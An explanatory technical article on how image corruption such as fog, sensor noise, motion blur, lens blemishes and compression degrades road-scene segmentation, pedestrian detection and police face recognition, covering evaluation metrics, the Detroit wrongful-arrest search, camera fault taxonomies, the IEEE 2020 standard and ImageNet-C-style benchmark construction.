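# How image corruption affects computer vision pipelines, from road-scene segmentation to face recognition

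## What a perception pipeline is and what image corruption means

A perception pipeline is the chain of steps that turns light on a camera sensor into a decision, such as braking a car or naming a suspect. Image corruption is any change to an image that lowers its quality without changing what the scene contains. Examples include noise in dark frames, blur from a moving camera, blocky patterns from heavy compression, fog, and dirt on the lens. Cars and police forces use such images every day, but developers usually train and test their models on much better ones. How much worse a system performs on corrupted images depends on which step the corruption affects and what the later steps do with the result.

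### One frame in a car

In a car's front camera, light passes through the lens to a sensor, where a mosaic of colour filters lets each pixel record only red, green or blue. An image signal processor (ISP), in hardware or software, then turns these raw readings into a colour image. Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues (2019) describe the usual steps in *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception*. The ISP evens out the darkening towards the edge of the lens, removes the colour cast of street lighting, corrects defective pixels, smooths noise, fills in the missing colours, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast. It also sets the exposure for the next frame, so a bad setting caused by one frame can affect later ones.

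Many of these steps are designed to make images look good to people. Yahiaoui and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Valeo warn that the same settings can harm computer vision. Heavy smoothing removes the fine gradients that many algorithms rely on, and heavy sharpening creates false second edges beside real ones. In a small trial, they tuned only a sharpening step in front of a pedestrian detector and reported a 14% improvement in accuracy. The figure is only suggestive because sharpening was a stand-in for real ISP tuning. Still, it is a good reason to test the ISP as part of the system, which is not possible with a dataset of finished colour images.

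The finished image goes to the perception models. One model labels every pixel as road, pavement, pedestrian and so on, and another draws a box around the pedestrian. A tracker links that box to boxes in earlier frames and estimates a speed. A prediction module projects the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a trajectory for the car, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this modular layout as the dominant one for more than two decades.

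Each module often passes only selected quantities to the next, such as position, velocity and distance, according to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on a combined camera and lidar model. The planner therefore receives a list of objects, with no record of the dusk or noise in the image. If a pedestrian is missing from that list, the planner will not brake for them. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, a small perception error that can lead to a wrong path and a collision.

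Newer cars depart from this layout. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera input to vehicle controls with a single neural network, an approach known as end-to-end driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between the two, in which components exchange learned embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise the sensor data) as well as explicit objects, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory the model produces. Corruption enters all these designs through the camera, but they differ in where an assessor can look for it. A modular system exposes an object list that anyone can compare with the street, while a single network may expose little besides its driving commands.

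### One frame in a police search

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face-recognition match. The search that led to it is unusually well documented because the lawsuit that followed made the records public. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the search step by step. A surveillance camera recorded a theft, and the three stills taken from the footage had few pixels on the face. An assessment rated their quality as "poor", but the police submitted one anyway as the probe, the face image to search for.

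Face recognition products follow much the same steps, which Grother (2026) lists in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The algorithm finds the face, aligns it to a standard position, converts it into an embedding and compares that embedding with others to get a similarity score. Good embeddings are close together for photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people.

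In the Williams case, the gallery (the set of enrolled faces) held about 49 million images, mostly from driving licences, state identity cards and arrests. Two recognition engines each returned a list of 243 candidates. An expired licence photo of Williams ranked ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. His current licence photo was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. A human analyst reviewed the candidates, reported several features consistent with the probe, and picked Williams as the investigative lead.

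Despite the "poor" rating, every later step produced the same kind of output as it would have from a sharp portrait, first a ranked list and then a name. Two licence photos of the same man fared very differently, which suggests that the probe did little to single out any one face.

### Segmentation and detection scores

Semantic segmentation takes an image and returns one class label for every pixel. It does not separate individuals, so two overlapping pedestrians form a single region. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), the paper behind a standard street-scene benchmark, scores each class by intersection over union:

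IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the pixels the model correctly assigned to the class, FP those it wrongly assigned to it, and FN those it missed. Suppose pedestrians cover 1,000 pixels, and a model labels 900 pixels as pedestrian, 750 of them correctly. Then TP is 750, FP is 150, FN is 250, and the IoU is 750 / 1,150, or 0.65.

Mean IoU (mIoU) is the unweighted average of the IoU scores for each class, from 0 for entirely wrong to 1 for perfect. With road at 0.95, car at 0.85 and pedestrian at 0.65, mIoU is 0.82. If fog cuts only the pedestrian score, to 0.35, mIoU falls to just 0.72, although the model has lost nearly half its score on the class that matters most. Per-class figures are therefore important when judging a corruption test. IoU is calculated from pixels pooled across the whole test set, so one pedestrian close to the camera can outweigh dozens in the distance. To offset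 this, the Cityscapes benchmark adds a second score for traffic participants that weights pixels by the size of the object they belong to.

An object detector returns a list of detections, each with a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score (*What's in the Black Box?*, 2022). A detection usually counts as correct if its class is right, its box overlaps the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5, and no earlier detection has been matched to that object. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box of the same size shifted sideways by 10 pixels has an IoU of 3,000 / 5,000, or 0.60, and passes. If the shift is 15 pixels, the IoU falls to 2,500 / 5,500, or 0.45, and the benchmark records a false detection and a missed pedestrian, even though a planner might have braked in time with either box.

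Suppose a scene contains ten pedestrians and a detector predicts nine boxes, seven of which match a pedestrian. The other two boxes are false detections, and three pedestrians are missed. Precision, the share of boxes that are right, is 7/9 or 0.78. Recall, the share of pedestrians found, is 7/10 or 0.70. Plotting precision against recall as the confidence cut-off changes gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for that class. The mean over all classes, mAP, is the usual headline figure. Plain accuracy can't be calculated for detection because it requires a count of true negatives. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing image-analysis metrics, points out that detection has none, since nobody can count the places where a detector rightly drew no box.

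### Verification and search

One-to-one verification, one of two forms of face recognition, takes two face images and returns a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the software accepts the pair as the same person if the score reaches it. Accepting two different people is a false match, and rejecting two images of the same person is a false non-match. If the software accepts 10 of 10,000 different-person pairs, its false match rate (FMR) is 0.1%. If it rejects 20 of 1,000 same-person pairs, its false non-match rate is 2%.

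One-to-many search compares a probe with all N images in a gallery and returns a candidate list. Testers have to separate searches for people who are enrolled in the gallery from searches for people who are not. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person. A search for someone who is not enrolled is called mate-absent, and any candidate it returns is wrong. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of mate-absent searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold.

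*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reports a test of the search software used with the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for enrolled people and 3,914 for people who were not enrolled, against about 180,000 images. It reported hit rates, which can be subtracted from 100% to get the false negative identification rate (FNIR).

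| Threshold | FNIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software missed about 35 enrolled people and returned a wrong candidate in about 106 searches for people who were not enrolled. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the wrong candidates but led to about 285 misses. These figures measure clean accuracy, which is performance on uncorrupted images. The faces were in focus, with roughly 200 pixels between the eyes. The National Physical Laboratory cautions that scores shift with image quality and that the threshold may need tuning, so a threshold chosen from this table may not give the same error rates on a still from a car park camera.

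Small changes in the false match rate grow large in a big gallery. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula for software that runs a search as N separate comparisons:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

For a gallery of 180,000 images and a false match rate of one in ten million, FPIR is about 1.8%. If bad images raise the false match rate to one in a million, FPIR rises to about 16%. In a gallery of 49 million, FPIR is 99% at the lower false match rate. The formula is only a guide because a sizeable minority of algorithms search in other ways, and some of those keep FPIR steady as the gallery grows.

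Many police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, and a person decides whether any of them match. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that FPIR is then 100%, because a search for someone who is not enrolled still returns a full list. If the Detroit thief was not in the gallery, all 486 candidates were wrong, and the analyst was the only check before an arrest.

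### What counts as corruption

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines common corruptions as changes to an image's appearance that leave its semantic content alone. Because the correct answer stays the same, the difference between a pipeline's scores on the clean and corrupted versions of a scene measures the corruption's effect.

Vision models can also fail because a scene is unusual, even when the image is not corrupted. *VISLIX* (2025), a paper on finding weaknesses in vision models, gives the example of a model failing to detect a red car riding on top of a truck. The car's odd position is the likely cause, and a better camera would not help. Error rates can also differ between populations. In the UK test, at a threshold of 0.80, FPIR was 0.04% for White subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, although the photographs were generally of good quality.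 Real conditions mix these effects. Snowfall blurs the view and also covers the lane markings, so a drop in score between a summer drive and a winter one does not measure corruption alone.

An adversarial input is an image that someone has deliberately altered by computing the small change most likely to fool a particular model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the ImageNet-C test set, expresses the difference between adversarial inputs and common corruptions in two formulas. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label.

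Corruption robustness: the average, over corruptions c, of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness: the minimum, over changes δ smaller than a budget b, of P( f(x + δ) = y )

If blur, fog and noise are equally common and a classifier scores 80%, 70% and 30% under them, its corruption robustness is the average, 60%. The same classifier may score near zero on the adversarial measure, because a single well-chosen δ is enough to bring that score down. Yahiaoui and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing one chosen pixel could cause about 71% of the test images to be misclassified, though they admit that the case is extreme. The experiment shows how much harm one altered pixel can do, but it doesn't estimate the usual harm from a dead pixel, which occurs at a random position.

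*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that greater robustness to adversarial changes does not imply greater robustness to common corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich did find one adversarial defence that helped with everyday disturbances, so the two properties can be related, but an assessment still has to measure them separately.

### Why networks fail on images that people can read

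Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels on the training images. If those images are clean, training does not favour features that survive noise or blur. Fine texture and crisp edges may predict the labels very well, and the network will come to depend on them. Noise then adds texture that belongs to no object, and blur removes crisp edges even when a person's outline is still obvious to a human viewer. The values inside the network move into ranges that training never covered, but the last layer still returns a class. This is a general account, and how much each effect matters will vary with the model and the type of corruption.

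Hendrycks and Dietterich gathered evidence that people could cope with snow, blur, pixelation and new combinations of these, while the classifiers of the time could not. Further training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds. Newer networks have replaced those and start from far more varied data.

Software sometimes outperforms people on degraded images, though. Merino and colleagues asked 100 untrained volunteers whether pairs of face images, one sharp and one reduced to a few pixels, showed the same person. With 10 pixels between the pupils, the volunteers judged 50.7% of pairs correctly, while a matcher based on ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition method, judged 95.3% correctly. At 5 pixels the matcher dropped to 26.6%, below the volunteers' 35.9%, and accepted 21 of 32 different-person pairs as the same person. The percentages are rough because there were only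 64 pairs at each resolution, all chosen to be hard, but the matcher's drop between 10 and 5 pixels is too large to be an accident of the sample.

### What an assessment has to find out

Studying image corruption starts with identifying which faults occur where the camera is mounted, how often and how strongly they occur, and which ones occur together. Fog that blinds two cameras at once is a common-cause failure, so a second camera does not protect against it.

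The assessor then measures how much accuracy each task loses compared with its results on clean images, for each class and at the threshold the operator actually uses. This loss may not reflect the effect on the system's final decision. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, notes that perception modules may optimise detection metrics that are only weakly related to planning. The assessor therefore has to trace errors through to the final decision, such as whether the car brakes or which name goes on the lead sheet, to see which errors affect it.

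It also matters whether anything in the system detects bad images. A degradation monitor, a component that judges during operation whether images are good enough to rely on, could do this. A human reviewer may not, though operators often assume one will. In the face-matching test, volunteers' accuracy fell from 66.2% to 50.7% between 30 pixels and 10, while their average certainty, on a scale from 0 to 100%, fell only from 79.3% to 77%.

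## Listing the faults that a camera and its processing can produce

An assessor needs a list of possible faults before building any tests, and the simplest way to compile one is to follow the path from the scene to the stored image. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into four stages: the environment, the optics and sensor, the image signal processor (ISP) and video codec (the software that compresses footage), and the system that transfers the data. Blur can arise at several of these stages, so a bad frame's appearance often does not show where the fault lies. The origin determines the remedy. For example, wiping the lens removes dirt but does not reduce blur from a long exposure.

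### Fog, rain and glare

Fog droplets scatter some of the light from a distant car away from the camera and scatter daylight into it, which makes the scene look paler. Both effects grow with distance, so a pedestrian 10 metres away may look almost normal while one at 80 metres fades to grey. Becker and colleagues note that the fog filters in common robustness tests use simple approximations, whereas physically based simulations account for depth and lighting. A filter that ignores distance will make near objects too faint or far ones too clear.

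Falling rain streaks the image, and drops that settle on the lens or windshield bend light and distort small patches of it. Condensation, which forms when the outside temperature drops sharply, leaves halos around lights. Ice can cover the lens completely.

Glare comes from a strong light source in or near the frame, such as a low sun or an oncoming headlamp. Light scattered inside the lens brightens the dark parts of the image and reduces contrast. Reflections between the lens elements can also produce flare, a line of coloured spots across the image that may cover a pedestrian or a sign.

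### Dirt, blemishes and optical faults

Dirt on the outer lens is too close to be in focus, so it usually appears as a soft smear or a dim patch. Dirt inside the lens looks similar, but a driver cannot wipe it off.

Debris that settles on the image sensor during manufacture casts a more definite shadow, known as a blemish, at the same place in every frame. Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, investigated how large and dark a blemish must be before Valeo should scrap the camera. Their model of the share of light lost at each pixel can be written as

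f = Q · exp(−(d² / 2)^P)

where Q is the loss at the darkest point and d is the distance from the centre, scaled to the size of the blemish. With P = 1 the shadow fades gradually, like a bell curve. With a large P it becomes an even disc with a hard edge.

The team added these shadows to street images and ran YOLOv5, a widely used detector they had fine-tuned only on clean images. In the worst case, they placed a blemish on every object. Blemishes up to 10 pixels wide made no noticeable difference, and the critical width was about 20 pixels. The darkest blemishes raised the share of missed objects by up to 12.8 percentage points, which would take the miss rate for cars from about 30% to 43%. For the largest quarter of objects, generally the nearest, the rise never exceeded one percentage point.

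Random placement did much less harm, raising the miss rate by no more than 1.2 points even with 1% of the image covered. In a frame of 1280 × 720 pixels, 1% is 9,216 pixels, or about 29 blemishes, each 20 pixels across. (The paper equates 9,216 pixels with 0.01%, so anyone who reuses the method should recalculate the coverage.) A blemish hides small, distant objects most easily, but a randomly placed blemish is also least likely to land on them.

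These tests used single frames. When the camera is on a moving car, an object obscured by a blemish will often become visible within a few frames, but on a fixed camera the same blemish could block the view of a doorway for years.

Defocus spreads each point of light into a disc, so fine detail disappears while large shapes remain visible. Possible causes include a knock to the lens, a failed focus motor, and heat, which changes the spacing of the parts. Defocus also depends on distance, so a camera focused on the far end of a car park may blur a face near the entrance.

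A car's front camera often looks through the windshield, so the glass is part of its optics. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) found that distortions from the glass can significantly worsen a model's results. The risk is greatest when the training images came from a roof-mounted camera and the camera used on the road sits behind the windshield.

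The usual windshield test measures refractive power, which is how strongly the glass acts as a lens. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) shows that a windshield can pass this test and still degrade the image. Refractive power depends on how the light's wavefront curves along the horizontal axis x and the vertical axis y. Oblique astigmatism, which blurs some diagonal lines more than others, bends the wavefront in proportion to xy. The second derivatives of xy with respect to x and to y are both zero, so the test does not detect this astigmatism. An assessor should therefore ask for image measurements taken through the installed glass.

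### Noise, saturation and dead pixels

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, and each pixel converts them into electrons. If a pixel collects S electrons on average, the count varies from frame to frame by about the square root of S. This variation is shot noise. It comes from the physics of light, as *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) explains, so even a perfect sensor would have it. The electronics add read noise, r, when they measure the charge. Because the two are independent, their squares add, which gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

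SNR = S / sqrt(S + r²)

With a read noise of 3 electrons, a pixel holding 10,000 electrons has an SNR of about 100, so its value varies by about 1%. A pixel holding 25 electrons has an SNR of about 4.3 and varies by 23%. If a wall gives 25 electrons per pixel, a dark coat in front of it that reflects 20% less light gives 20. That difference of 5 electrons is smaller than the 5.8 electrons of noise in a single wall pixel. A model can still find the coat by combining many pixels, but fine detail such as the edge of a sleeve may be lost.

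Read noise matters mainly in the dark. *Exposure-Referred Signal-to-Noise Ratio for Digital Image Sensors* (Gnanasambandam and Chan, 2021) gives a range of 2 to tens of electrons for conventional CMOS sensors, the type in most cameras. At 10 electrons, the SNR of the dark pixel falls from 4.3 to 2.2, while that of the bright pixel stays above 99. Two cameras that perform similarly in daylight may therefore differ greatly at night. The formula also leaves out some sources of noise, including dark current, the electrons that heat releases in the sensor even when no light falls on it.

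Binning, which adds neighbouring pixels together, reduces noise but lowers resolution. Combining four pixels of 25 electrons each doubles the SNR to about 8.6 but halves the image's width and height in pixels. This may suit detecting a nearby car better than a search that needs detail in a small face.

Saturation, the opposite problem, occurs when a pixel has collected all the electrons it can hold, often thousands, and further light no longer changes its reading. A number plate in direct headlamp light may become a white rectangle, and no later processing can recover the digits from that frame. Gnanasambandam and Chan point out that the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measured at the sensor's output is misleading here. A saturated pixel's reading hardly varies, so its SNR heads towards infinity even though the reading no longer reflects differences in brightness. They recommend a version of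 the SNR that accounts for how much the output still responds to light.

A dead pixel gives no useful reading and often shows as a dark point, while a hot pixel stays bright. Yahiaoui and colleagues note that the number of defective pixels grows over a sensor's lifetime. The ISP normally fills them in from their neighbours, so an ageing sensor's defects can stay hidden until the list of known defects is out of date. Sensors can also show banding, parallel lines that are easiest to see in dark areas.

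### Exposure time and motion

Motion blur appears when an object moves across the image while the sensor is collecting light. For motion parallel to the image plane, the formula in *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) amounts to

blur length = focal length in pixels × lateral speed × exposure time / distance

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, an object 20 metres away that moves sideways at 10 metres per second relative to the camera leaves a blur 5 pixels long. At 10 metres, the blur would be 10 pixels long.

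When a car drives straight ahead, by contrast, objects near the centre of the image hardly blur, and those towards the edges blur more. An object's blur in pixels is roughly its distance from the image centre in pixels, multiplied by the distance the car travels during the exposure and divided by the distance to the object. At 30 metres per second, with the same 10-millisecond exposure, an object 20 metres ahead and 400 pixels from the centre blurs by about 6 pixels. A single blur filter applied to the whole frame does not reproduce this variation.

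A shorter exposure reduces blur but collects less light. Halving the exposure to 5 milliseconds cuts the blur in the first example from 5 pixels to 2.5, but it also cuts the dark pixel's signal from 25 electrons to 12.5 and its SNR from 4.3 to 2.7. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a paper on camera simulation, describes two other ways to brighten the image. A wider aperture admits more light but narrows the range of distances in focus, and a higher gain (the ISO setting) makes noise more visible.

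High-gain images look noisy mainly because cameras use high gain when few photons are available. Amplifying a weak signal early can actually improve the SNR, because most sensors add far more read noise after the amplifier than before it, according to *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* (2025). Comparisons of gain settings should therefore keep the light and exposure time constant, to separate the effect of gain from the effect of having fewer photons.

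Many CMOS sensors use a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row. In the 20-metre example, the object crosses the image at 500 pixels per second. If the sensor takes 20 milliseconds to read all its rows, the bottom of a full-height pole will be 10 pixels out of line with the top, and the pole will appear to lean. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but doesn't correct the lean. If the camera mount vibrates, row-by-row reading also makes straight lines wobble.

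Short exposures can also miss the light from LED lamps, many of which flicker too quickly for people to notice. If a traffic signal is dark for 5 milliseconds in every cycle, a 1-millisecond exposure can fall entirely within that period and record a lit signal as unlit. The frame may be sharp, well exposed and free of noise, so it would probably pass a general check of image quality.

### Errors in the ISP

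The ISP can turn a good sensor reading into a poor image. Colour is a common source of error, in addition to the excessive smoothing and sharpening already described. Yahiaoui and colleagues give the example of telling a yellow lane marking from a white one under orange sodium street lamps. If the white balance preserves the orange cast that people expect, the two markings may be hard for a model to distinguish. Removing the cast might help, but they knew of no detailed study of whether it does.

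Errors in demosaicing, the step that fills in each pixel's missing colours, produce zigzag edges and false colours in fine patterns such as railings. Correcting for the lens's darkening towards the edges of the image amplifies both signal and noise there. On a wide-angle camera, crossing traffic often first appears in these noisier areas.

Tone errors change how brightness in the scene maps to brightness in the image. If the black level is wrong, dark clothing may merge with a dark road even though the sensor recorded a difference. Strong contrast enhancement can separate the two again, but it also amplifies noise. Exposure involves a similar trade-off. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that a headlamp detector may work best on an underexposed image, in which the lamps do not spread into large white patches, while detecting objects in shadow may require a brighter image.

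An ISP setting usually applies to every camera of the same model, so a bad software update can affect a whole fleet at once, which is another common-cause failure. The assessment should record the ISP software version and settings along with the perception model's version.

### Compression, lost frames and low resolution

Uncompressed colour video at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 25 frames per second takes up about 1.2 gigabits per second. A recorder limited to 4 megabits per second has room for about one three-hundredth of that. The codec saves space by storing fine detail coarsely or discarding it. Heavy compression leaves visible block edges, ripples around sharp outlines, and bands in areas that should shade smoothly. Noise takes many bits to store because it changes at random in every frame, so dark footage, which is noisier, often degrades most at a fixed data rate.

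Video codecs also save space by storing most frames as changes from other frames, with a complete keyframe at intervals. Losing a keyframe can therefore damage every frame up to the next one, which could be 50 frames if keyframes are two seconds apart in 25-frame-per-second video. The damaged frames may show smears of colour, or pieces of an earlier scene moving with a new object.

A faulty connection can also drop frames or repeat old ones. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers a metre between frames, so one missing frame leaves a two-metre gap. A repeated frame looks normal by itself and can be detected only by checking its timestamp or comparing it with neighbouring frames. Tests that use only still images will miss faults of this kind.

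Low resolution can come from the sensor, a distant subject or later resizing. If a person's pupils are 6 centimetres apart and the face is 6 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the pupils are 10 pixels apart in the image. Halving the video's width and height reduces that distance to 5 pixels. In the face-matching test by Merino and colleagues, the software's accuracy fell sharply between those two values. Enlarging the image afterwards adds pixels but does not restore the lost detail.

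### What the published fault lists help an assessor find

*RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2022) gives the most detailed list of faults for a vehicle's colour camera. It lists 26 failure modes across the lens, camera body, colour filter, sensor and ISP, ranging from scratched lenses and condensation to an ISP that stops responding. For each one, it gives the component, the cause and the effect on the output, which is either an altered image or no image. This helps an assessor decide which part to inspect and which faults the car could detect from the absence of an image.

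They could not rate the risk of each failure because they had no reliable data on how often it occurs. They simulated many of the failures on street images and tested six car detectors of the time on the results. Large brightness changes and strong blur severely harmed detection. Flare reduced one detector's average precision from 89% to 57%. Uncorrected coloured fringes also caused heavy losses in most cases, although a person might see them as a minor flaw. By contrast, even 500 dead pixels lowered no detector's score by more than about 4 points.

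Ceccarelli and Secci then ran a camera-only driving model in a simulator, with 150 trips on clean images and 150 for each of 17 failure settings. The car collided 4 times on clean images and 5 times with a single dead pixel. Blur, strong noise, condensation, a broken lens and a black image gave the worst results. Most of the detectors had tolerated most of the simulated lens scratches, yet a broken lens was among the worst failures for driving. The simulator test used smaller images and a different model, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they show why an assessor should test a fault on more than one task before ruling it out.

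The detectors are several generations old, so the ranking may have changed. The catalogue is still a useful checklist, though it omits fog, motion blur, video compression and dropped frames.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) groups the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. An assessor can use the grouping to decide which safety analysis should cover a fault. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctioning electronics. Fog falls under ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the conditions. A lens heater that is broken on a frosty morning needs both analyses, and if separate teams carry them out, they could easily overlook the combination.

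Calibration faults belong on the list even though the image may look flawless. If vibration turns a camera by one degree and the software still assumes the old angle, it will place an object 50 metres away almost 0.9 metres to one side of its true position. Possenti and colleagues also observe that public datasets for difficult driving conditions concentrate on weather, so an assessor who relies on them will see few hardware, calibration or software faults. The team's toolkit can simulate such faults, with 41 routines for cameras.

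Becker and colleagues sort corruptions into 12 groups by both cause and visible effect. Defocus, motion blur and excessive smoothing by the ISP, for example, all blur the image but have different causes, so a detector that passes a test with one may fail with another. Their scheme is the most useful for finding gaps in a set of tests, because an assessor can place every planned test in a grid of causes and effects and look for empty cells.

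The scheme also helps assessors identify tests that share a name but differ in strength. At the lowest severity level, one software library's "Gaussian blur" measurably altered the images, while another's left them unchanged. Becker and colleagues tested more recent detectors, including YOLOv10, and found that simulated camera and system failures caused abrupt drops in performance that the usual filters did not represent well. Some of the groupings are a matter of convention. White noise, for example, can come from the sensor or the ISP, so an assessor should record the actual mechanism next to the group label.

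### The IEEE standard for car cameras

IEEE (2025), the engineering standards body, approved IEEE 2020-2024, the standard developed as IEEE P2020, in December 2024. It published the standard in March 2025 and lists it as active. The standard sets out common methods for measuring the image quality of car cameras, so that carmakers and suppliers can compare results. Imatest, a test company that helped to write the standard, lists its seven performance indicators on the page *IEEE 2020*: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range (the span from darkest to brightest detail), spatial frequency response (a measure of sharpness), flicker and contrast.

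These seven indicators cover many of the faults described above, and an assessor can ask a camera supplier for the results. They do not cover compression damage, dirt or dropped frames, and a perception model may still perform poorly in fog even if its camera scores well on all seven. IEEE has authorised a further project under the P2020 name. Its scope adds the effects of installing the camera in a vehicle and of changing conditions during operation, which could help with problems such as windshield distortion.

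### Deliberate interference

People can also disturb a camera on purpose. Ceccarelli and Secci cite experiments in which light blinded vehicle cameras, and note that a laser can damage a camera permanently. *SoK* (2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, also cites research on interference by sound and by injected electrical signals. The resulting images may show what looks like glare, blur or a sensor fault, so tests for accidental faults cover some of the same symptoms. But accident statistics are little help in estimating how likely an attack is, because an attacker can choose the time and place. An assessment should list deliberate interference separately and refer it to security specialists.

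### How the list differs for a car and a surveillance camera

The same faults can affect both kinds of camera, but their usual causes and their timing differ.

| Fault | Moving car camera | Fixed surveillance camera |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | Mostly from the car's own movement; stronger towards the image edges | From moving people and vehicles; worse with long exposures at night |
| Dirt and water | Spray, salt and insects, sometimes within seconds | Dust and cobwebs that build up over weeks |
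| Glare | Changes with every turn or tunnel | Often returns at the same time of day |
| Optics | Windshield distortion, vibration, shifts in calibration | Scratched covers, poor focus at some distances |
| Compression | Often little or none before the onboard models | Often heavy, sometimes repeated during export |
| Lost frames | Disturb estimates of speed and position | May remove the clearest view of a face |

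A person walking past a surveillance camera at 1.5 metres per second moves 6 centimetres during a 40-millisecond exposure, so the blur in the image is about as long as the gap between the pupils. Moving the camera closer or using a longer lens enlarges the face and the blur equally. To reduce the blur relative to the face, the operator needs a shorter exposure, which requires more light or a more sensitive camera.

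The published lists are much more useful for cars than for surveillance. Standards for surveillance image quality exist, but Sven Fleck, vice-chair of the IEEE working group, said in AutoSens' *Major Car Brands encouraged to contribute to vital standards work* that they have no direct equivalent for autonomous vehicles, where image quality affects safety. Conversely, a good result under the car standard is weak evidence of image quality for a face in compressed night footage.

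For a surveillance system, the list should also include faults introduced after the video leaves the camera. The recorder compresses the video, an officer may export it in another format, and someone may then take a screenshot, crop the face and enlarge it before the face search. Each step can remove detail or add artefacts. The assessor should obtain the original recording where possible and compare it with the image submitted as the probe.

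## Building a test set of corrupted images

Turning a list of faults into a test set means choosing which faults to include, how severe to make them, where in the pipeline to apply them, which images to start from, and which labels to score against. Most published tests take these choices from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built for image classifiers, models that name the main object in a photograph. These choices work well for comparing research models, but someone assessing a particular camera will need to change several of them.

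### How ImageNet-C defines a corruption

ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types in four categories:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

A program applies each type of corruption at five severity levels to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. This gives 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, or 3.75 million images from the 50,000 originals. The program also varies the details where it can, so each foggy image gets its own fog pattern.

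The severity level sets a parameter in the program, such as the amount of noise or the width of the blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich say the results range "from negligible to pulverizing". The levels have no physical unit, so nobody can look up which one corresponds to 100 metres of visibility.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. For corruption c, with E the error rate at severity level s:

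CE(c) = sum of E(model, s, c) over the five levels / sum of E(AlexNet, s, c) over the five levels

The average over all 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, had an mCE of 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors on corrupted images as AlexNet. But its error rate on clean images was also much lower, 23.9% against 43.5%. A second version of the score, which first subtracts each model's clean error, was 105%, meaning that ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. An assessor should therefore report the clean score, the corrupted score and the difference between them.

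Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and supply four others for use during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. They also point out that ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every noise image also contains a little compression damage.

### Carrying the recipe over to other tasks

The same filters work on any image. In 2019 Claudio Michaelis and colleagues applied them to the detection datasets COCO and PASCAL VOC and to the Cityscapes street scenes, keeping the original boxes and masks as labels. The corrupted street-scene set, Cityscapes-C, uses the 500 validation images from Cityscapes.

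Becker and colleagues assembled a larger detection test, COCO-Degradation, from 19 filters in the ImageNet-C style, 24 from research on perceived image quality and 16 simulated camera or system failures. Applying each at five levels to 5,000 images produces about 1.5 million corrupted images.

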